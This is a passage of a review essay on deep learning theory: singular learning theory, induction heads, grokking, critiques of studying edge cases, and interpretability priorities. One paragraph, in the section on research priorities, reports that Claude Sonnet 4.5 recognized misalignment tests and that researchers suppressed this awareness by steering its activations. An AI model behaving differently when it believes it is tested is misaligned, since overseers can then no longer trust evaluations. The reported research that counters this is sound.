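Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested singular learning theory on induction heads in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, first released as *The Developmental Landscape of In-Context Learning*. They studied a two-layer, attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters and a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learns linear regression from examples in its input. They estimated the local learning coefficient (LLC) throughout training, marked a boundary wherever its curve leveled off, and then looked for changes in behavior and internal structure between the boundaries.

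| Model | Training steps | Main change found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0 to 900 | Predicts from the current token alone |
| Language | 900 to 6,500 | Learns common short phrases and uses word position |
| Language | 6,500 to 8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| Language | 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| Language | After 17,000 | None |
| Regression | 0 to 1,000 | Makes the best prediction that ignores earlier examples |
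| Regression | 1,000 to 40,000 | Learns from the examples in its input |
| Regression | 40,000 to 320,000 (two stages) | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights fall to zero |
| Regression | After 320,000 | None |

The LLC thus detected the formation of the induction circuit without prior knowledge of the circuit, an advantage over the progress measures for grokking. Similar stages appeared with other random seeds. In the regression model, standard measures of the loss's curvature did not show the same clear boundaries.

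This was still a less demanding test than the polygons, because nobody calculated beforehand when the boundaries should fall, and Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes only after drawing them. They describe the link as preliminary and call for experiments on whether it is causal. Other theories can also account for the order of the stages. *Learning In-context n-grams with Transformers* (2025) explains long plateaus by showing that simpler solutions, which predict from fewer preceding tokens, sit near points where the loss has almost no slope, so training slows down there regardless of the Bayesian posterior.

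Some results don't fit the standard SLT account, in which growing data lead the posterior to accept more complexity in return for lower loss. The estimated LLC fell while the previous-token heads were forming, and also during the two long late stages of the regression model. If a later solution is both simpler and at least as accurate, the free energy formula favors it from the start, so additional data can't explain a switch to it. Hoogland and colleagues note that lowering the LLC at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but they regard a full account of these stages as an open problem. Grokking raises the same difficulty because the network replaces memorization with a more efficient solution long after its training loss is low.

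The stages also led the program to revise its claim about suddenness. In its early 2024 progress report, Timaeus wrote that the transitions were consistent with SLT's definition but not necessarily fast in training steps. The second stage of the regression model, for example, lasted 39,000 steps. Timaeus started calling the transitions "developmental stages", as biologists do. Separating SLT's idea of a transition from the shape of a curve makes sense, but it also makes the original conjecture harder to refute, because a slow change no longer counts against it.

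A later experiment tested the tradeoff between accuracy and complexity more directly. In its review of 2024, Timaeus describes transformers trained on different numbers of regression tasks. The transformers memorized the tasks when there were few and learned a general method when there were many. With an intermediate number, they first learned the general method and later replaced it with memorization, roughly the reverse of grokking. The estimated LLC of the memorizing solution rose with the number of tasks, which fits the idea that memorizing many tasks adds more complexity than the gain in accuracy justifies. In this experiment, measured complexity helps explain which solution a network ends up with, as well as marking when the solution changes.

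### Bayesian inference and gradient descent

All these results are subject to Vanessa Kosoy's objection that SLT doesn't yet connect ideal Bayesian inference to gradient descent. No computer can do ideal Bayesian inference for a large network, so she suggested extending SLT to a method they can run, perhaps random sampling that approaches the Bayesian answer over time. Some geometric quantity might then determine how long the method takes. She also thought SLT still had to explain what distinguishes successful architectures such as transformers from other models with many equivalent weight settings.

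The toy model supports the partial reply from Hoogland and colleagues that Bayesian learning and training both depend on the loss landscape, since the same polygons govern the posterior and the path of training. But the two can still have different transitions, as the missing step from pentagon to hexagon shows. The shared landscape also isn't evidence for SLT over other theories that explain plateaus by the shape of the loss. Murfet acknowledged in the AXRP interview that no rigorous argument justifies applying results about Bayesian learning to training, and that the relation between n and training time is unclear.

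Other critics asked for predictions. *The shallow reality of 'deep learning theory'* (Hoogland, 2023) called SLT the most likely route to a theory of deep learning. One reader replied that theories in the field had mostly rationalized what people already knew, and another objected that SLT had yet to predict non-trivial properties of real networks. The polygon result provides such a prediction for a toy model. The language-model stages meet the demand only partly, because SLT indicated where to look for changes but not what they would be.

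### Larger models

The loss curves of large models rarely show plateaus. Murfet conjectures that this is because a large model learns many things at once, so its loss keeps falling as it memorizes, say, the names of presidents, even while some other structure has stopped developing. Each stage would then involve only certain weights and certain kinds of text. Researchers look for such stages by estimating the LLC of a single attention head while holding all other weights fixed.

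The computation needed to estimate the LLC has been less of an obstacle than many expected. Timaeus reported that a few hundred samples often give consistent estimates even in models with billions of parameters, although sampling takes more memory than training. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Embryology of AI*, by 2025 the group had used the LLC to identify changes during training in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

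The newer tools also map what a network has learned. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured *susceptibilities*, which record how the loss on a particular token covaries with random variation in one attention head. Tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons should have similar susceptibilities. In a model with 14 million parameters, they sorted 780,000 tokens in context into 510 interpretable clusters, such as the opening brackets of mathematical functions. Half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in a somewhat larger model, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This is evidence that SLT's measurements are useful, but it doesn't test whether structure forms in Bayesian phase transitions.

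Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), working outside Timaeus, made a closer check in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. They used interventions to identify a circuit for matching brackets in a language model with a billion parameters, then compared the circuit with the geometry of the loss at 154 checkpoints. They found that the standard sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size, far enough to change the model's predictions, so the sampler's estimates didn't describe the geometry immediately around the trained weights.

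When Ji and colleagues kept the samples close enough to preserve the predictions, they found partial agreement. Changes in a component's total curvature correlated with changes in its causal importance (median 0.51), but the correlation was almost as high (0.50) when they replaced the component's own importance with the typical trend across the model. A count of constrained directions, which is closer to what the LLC should measure, tracked importance fairly well outside the circuit (0.47) but hardly at all inside it (0.09). They attribute this to circuit components growing stronger along directions that are already constrained, which adds nothing to the count.

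Ordinary curvature accounted for almost all of the estimate in this close neighborhood, so little of it came from the subtler geometry that distinguishes SLT. Yet the standard sampler, which strayed outside this neighborhood, tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unclosed bracket was, unlike any of the strictly local measurements. The standard estimate may therefore be useful for detecting learning even where it doesn't measure the quantity in Watanabe's formula.

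## Whether findings from small puzzles hold for large models

Researchers understand grokking and induction heads much better in small networks than in large ones. In *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, Jeffares and van der Schaar consider how much this matters, discussing grokking and two other well-known surprises. In *double descent*, the test loss falls, rises and then falls again as researchers train networks with more and more weights. The *lottery ticket hypothesis* holds that a large untrained network contains a smaller one that, if trained alone, could match the accuracy the large one reaches after training.

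Jeffares and van der Schaar call grokking, double descent and lottery tickets "edge cases" because they challenge intuitions but rarely appear when people build models for practical use. Double descent tends to disappear under ordinary precautions against overfitting, and studies of how language models improve with size generally don't show it. Finding a lottery ticket has usually meant training the large network first, which defeats the purpose of finding a smaller one to train instead. Jonathan Frankle, who proposed the lottery ticket hypothesis, said in 2023 that he no longer thought people should pursue it as a research area, although he still saw lessons in it about how to do science. Interest in the three phenomena is still high, with 389 papers accepted at three leading machine learning conferences in 2024 mentioning at least one of them.

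Explaining a phenomenon in isolation may be worth no more than solving a puzzle if the phenomenon causes no practical trouble. Jeffares and van der Schaar still think edge cases are worth studying as tests of general ideas about deep learning, since the experiments need few resources and the settings are often simple enough to analyze mathematically.

### Narrow and broad explanations

Their argument depends on distinguishing a *narrow ad hoc hypothesis*, which fits one phenomenon and predicts nothing beyond it, from a *broad explanatory theory*, which describes a general principle of deep learning and makes predictions in many settings.

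Jeffares and van der Schaar invented a narrow hypothesis to show how convincing one can look. They rounded the weights of a grokking network to whole numbers and counted the primes. The count, averaged over ten random seeds, rose with test accuracy, and computing it required no test data. One could then speculate that hidden arithmetic symmetries in the training data favor prime weights.

The real cause is that weights start near zero and grow during training. A weight must reach about 1.5 before it rounds to 2, the smallest prime, so the number of primes is a crude measure of how many weights have become large. An intervention would expose the problem. Moving one weight from 3.4 to 3.6 changes its rounded value from 3, a prime, to 4, a nonprime, but should barely change the network's answers.

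Jeffares and van der Schaar add that even the better explanation, based on the size of the weights, might be too narrow to be useful, even if it is true. For example, a complete record of every weight and gradient would explain any training run perfectly, but nobody would learn a general principle from it.

Studying double descent can correct a rule that people use elsewhere. According to the classical *bias-variance tradeoff*, a model's error on new data first falls and then rises as the model becomes more complex. Someone who trusts this rule will stop enlarging a model when its error starts to rise. Double descent suggests that this may be too early, because the error can fall again.

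Theories of grokking are harder to classify. The circuit efficiency theory correctly predicted ungrokking, but the prediction concerned the same addition task. The theory of lazy and rich training is arguably broader because it also worked on a digit classifier. Jeffares and van der Schaar accept that placing an explanation between the two extremes takes some subjective judgment.

They recommend that researchers catalog where a phenomenon occurs, from the simplest setting to the most complex, and share code that others can build on. They also recommend that a paper explain why its phenomenon is worth studying and compare its explanation with existing ones. They want more preregistration (publicly stating a hypothesis before testing it), more replication and more negative results. Their checklist includes what an explanation predicts outside its original setting, and whether the researcher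 has controlled for the choice of metric and the size of the starting weights.

Jeffares and van der Schaar answer two objections. The first is that some research needs no practical purpose. They reply that most people in deep learning want their work to be useful eventually, and they ask only for more thought about how. The second is that researchers already know this. They reply that published work on these phenomena often doesn't follow the practices one would expect if they did.

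The objection that nobody can predict which research will prove useful is harder to answer. They reply that a noisy estimate is still better than a random one, and that funders and researchers rely on such estimates all the time. This is plausible, but one of their own success stories suggests otherwise. They say Prieto and colleagues discovered the rounding problem in the softmax through studying grokking. But that work asked why small networks fail to grok without weight decay, which would have looked beforehand like a narrow question about an edge case.

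### Grokking on ordinary data

Researchers can produce grokking outside algorithmic tasks if they choose the conditions carefully. In *Omnigrok*, Liu and colleagues trained networks while holding the overall size of their weights fixed, and then compared different sizes. On small datasets, the training loss was low at any size above a threshold, but the test loss was low only around an intermediate size. A network that starts with oversized weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights reach the size at which it generalizes. If weight decay alone shrinks them, the wait is about

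t ≈ ln(w₀/w_c)/γ,

where w₀ is the starting size, w_c the size at which the network generalizes, and γ the strength of the decay. Weights that start eight times too large take three times as long as weights that start twice too large.

This suggested a recipe for grokking, which is to use little data and enlarge the starting weights. It worked on three kinds of data:

| Data | Training examples | Starting weights | Result |
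|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,000 of 60,000 | Enlarged | Test accuracy improves long after the network fits the training set |
| Film reviews | 1,000 of 50,000 | 6 times standard | Network fits the training set within 100 steps and starts to generalize around step 1,000, without a sharp jump |
| Molecules | 200 | 3 times standard | Test loss drops sharply around step 10,000 |

With standard starting weights, the networks trained on reviews and molecules did not grok. More data also prevented grokking. On the full set of reviews, training and test errors depended on weight size in similar ways, so large starting weights no longer produced low training error with high test error.

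Liu and colleagues call their recipe "a bit artificial" and note that it doesn't explain why networks grok algorithmic tasks from a standard initialization. They suggest that internal representations matter more in those tasks. A digit classifier with mediocre representations still gets about 95 percent of the test images right, so better ones can improve accuracy only a little. In modular addition, a network with poor representations does no better than guessing.

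These results support Jeffares and van der Schaar's claim that grokking is rare in practice, but they don't count against the theory that grokking needs scarce data and weights that are too large for the task. If that theory is right, ordinary training should seldom show grokking. The theory could correctly explain why grokking is absent from large models and still be of little use to the people who train them.

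### Grokking in a language model

Language models learn mostly during *pretraining*, in which they predict the next token in an enormous body of text. They usually train on each text only about once, whereas the networks that grok modular addition train on the same examples thousands of times. In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for grokking in ten evenly spaced checkpoints of OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. OLMoE is a *mixture of experts*, which means that a router in each layer sends each token through a few of that layer's many small subnetworks, called experts.

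Li and colleagues took 10,000 training texts from each of four domains, including mathematics and code. They counted a text as memorized once its loss stayed low and close to its final value. To measure generalization, they gave each checkpoint light extra training in following instructions, then tested it on benchmark questions.

One study found no grokking in a large model as a whole, because different texts reached a low loss at very different times. The researchers then sorted the texts by when the model memorized them and the benchmark questions by when it began to consistently answer them correctly, and paired groups with similar content. In four such pairs from mathematics, accuracy rose sharply some time after the loss had leveled off, which they call "local grokking". The delay was longer for texts that the model memorized later.

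Much of the leap comes from sorting the questions by when the model learned them. Suppose a model learns to answer one new question a day for a year. Its overall accuracy rises in a straight line, but its accuracy on the questions it learned in June is flat until June, rises during that month, and is flat again afterward. The sorting doesn't determine the delay between the two curves, but four pairs and ten checkpoints provide little evidence about that delay.

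The word "memorized" also means something weaker here than in modular addition. In a robustness check on one domain, Li and colleagues tried loss thresholds for memorization from 1.5 to 2.0. A loss of 2.0 means the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 14 percent, and a loss of 1.5 means about 22 percent. By contrast, the networks that Power and colleagues trained answered almost every training question correctly. Li and colleagues also point out that a text's loss may settle before the model has seen the text, and that earlier work might have counted this as generalization.

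The training and test measurements also involve different tasks in OLMoE, whereas in modular addition both involve sums. OLMoE's training measurement is how well the model predicts text, and its test measurement is how well the model answers questions after extra training, so a gap between them needn't mean that the model is replacing memorized answers with a general method. The study gives good reason to think that useful abilities keep improving after the loss on related text has leveled off, but it doesn't establish that this is the same phenomenon as grokking.

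After the model had memorized a group of related texts, it routed them through increasingly similar sequences of experts, while its loss on them barely changed. Pairs of one mathematical text and one piece of code showed no such steady trend, which suggests that the change was specific to related material. Two measures of routing correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy (0.92 to 0.99 in absolute value), while training loss tracked it much less consistently.

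Those correlations come from at most ten checkpoints, all from after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. Quantities that move steadily over the same period will correlate whether or not one causes the other, and nobody changed the routing to see what happened to accuracy. Li and colleagues' supporting theorem assumes fixed routing, so it can compare routing patterns but doesn't describe how routing changes during training. Still, the measures resemble the progress measures for modular addition. Looking inside a network for progress that the loss doesn't show may carry over to large models even if grokking doesn't.

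### Induction heads in larger language models

The evidence about induction heads is more direct, because researchers can find these heads in large models and delete them. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested the claim that induction heads carry out most in-context learning. It used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2.

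Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose outputs compactly encode the task that a prompt demonstrates. Suppose a prompt lists ten words with their opposites and then gives an eleventh word. The answer appears nowhere in the prompt, so copying an earlier token can't produce it. To find the heads that encode the task, they shuffled the ten answers, which made the examples uninformative. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts. If the correct answer became more probable, the head had supplied information about the task.

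Induction heads and heads that encode tasks are mostly distinct. In seven of the models, no head ranked in the top 2 percent on both scores, and in the others the overlap was 5 to 15 percent. But the two scores are correlated, and the top heads of either kind typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other score. Deleting induction heads without accounting for this correlation may therefore also remove heads that encode tasks.

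Yin and Steinhardt therefore ran the deletions twice. They replaced the outputs of up to 20 percent of a model's heads with average values and measured its accuracy on 19 *few-shot* tasks, which give a few worked examples in the prompt. In the first run, they deleted the top-scoring heads of each kind. Deleting function vector heads did more harm, but deleting induction heads also lowered accuracy. In the second run, they spared the top heads of the other kind. Deleting function vector heads still did a lot of harm, but in models with more than a billion parameters, deleting induction heads did about as little harm as deleting random ones.

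The difference grew with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally, so a researcher who studied only that model would have misjudged how much each kind matters in the larger ones. This is direct evidence against assuming that a mechanism is as important in a large model as in a small one.

Olsson and colleagues were not necessarily wrong, because they measured in-context learning differently, by the drop in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. When Yin and Steinhardt used this measure, induction heads mattered more than function vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as model size increased.

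The older score can also improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues noticed that deleting most other heads appeared to *increase* in-context learning. They explain that damage to ordinary prediction leaves more errors that context can help correct. If a deletion adds 0.3 to the loss on the 50th token and 0.1 to the loss on the 500th, the score improves by 0.2 even though the model predicts both tokens less well.

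Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through the training of the Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000. Function vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until training ended. Many function vector heads had behaved like induction heads early in training and then lost that behavior, but no head changed from a function vector head to an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that learning induction helps a model learn the more complex function vector mechanism. If so, removing induction heads during training should make function vector heads form late or not at all, but Yin and Steinhardt leave this test to future work.

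Most induction heads can be removed from a large, fully trained model with little loss of few-shot accuracy, even though that accuracy began to rise when they appeared. An observer who relied on timing alone could wrongly credit them with the whole ability. This also gives some support to Hoogland and colleagues' worry that abrupt transitions might be the exception. A researcher who looked only for sudden changes would have found the induction heads but could easily have missed the heads that matter more for few-shot tasks, which developed gradually.

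### The dispute over priorities

Researchers who accept all this evidence can still disagree about what to study. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned to work directly useful for AI safety. Nanda illustrates the reasoning in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* with a case from Anthropic. The company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behavior and found none, because the model had recognized the tests. Researchers measured the difference between its internal activity on a prompt about being tested and on a prompt about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. This suppressed the recognition enough for them to resume testing.

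Nanda stresses that attempts at near-complete reverse engineering contributed nothing to this success. He now advises researchers to pick a measurable task on current models that stands in for a future safety problem, and to judge their work by it. He still allows projects driven by curiosity, but his team aims to check after about two weeks whether they have found anything that helps with such a task. By that standard, an explanation of grokking in modular addition has little value until someone can use it on a current model.

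*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay giving an OpenAI researcher's personal view, defends the goal of understanding networks completely. It compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which yields scattered and sometimes misleading clues. It also argues that future AI will probably differ greatly from current models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may fail without warning, while an understanding of why it works should last longer.

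On this view, studying small models is a step toward understanding larger ones. Researchers who fully understood a model like GPT-1 would learn how to build an understandable GPT-2. As a sign of progress, the essay cites circuits of about half a dozen neurons and attention channels. A 2022 analysis of a roughly similar behavior involved more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The essay acknowledges that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because the newer circuits come from models trained specially to be interpretable, while the older analysis used an existing model.

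One critic replied that full understanding is impossible because no human can hold all the detail in a large model, and an explanation that leaves some out might miss hidden structure that makes it wrong. The critic still wanted ambitious work to continue because it may apply better to very different future systems. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about how much effort to spend on it. Neither position gives much support to studying training puzzles themselves, because the argument for using small models in ambitious work is that they help researchers develop methods and find recurring structures.

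Simon and colleagues value such puzzles as targets for theory, but they also think a good theory may fail in small, handcrafted cases. If they are right, a theory's failure on modular addition is only weak evidence against it, which weakens the argument for toy testbeds.

Small models do guide the training of large ones in one case. Under the usual conventions, the best step size for training falls as a network gets wider. Theorists worked out how to change the step size and the starting weights with width so that the best setting stays nearly constant. Engineers can then tune a narrow network, which takes less compute, and reuse its settings in a wide one. But the narrow network is a scaled-down copy that learns from the same data, and the theory specifies how to adjust for the difference in width. A network that adds modulo 113 also differs from a language model in its data and task, and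 nobody has a comparable rule for converting results from one to the other.

In April 2026, a reviewer of Simon and colleagues' paper complained on the forum LessWrong that deep learning theory had mostly explained facts people already knew, with the notable exception of rules for adjusting settings. A few days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the reviewer partly relented, having found some of the work on infinitely wide and deep networks much more interesting than expected. To answer the complaint about usefulness, theorists still need to make predictions in advance that turn out to be right.
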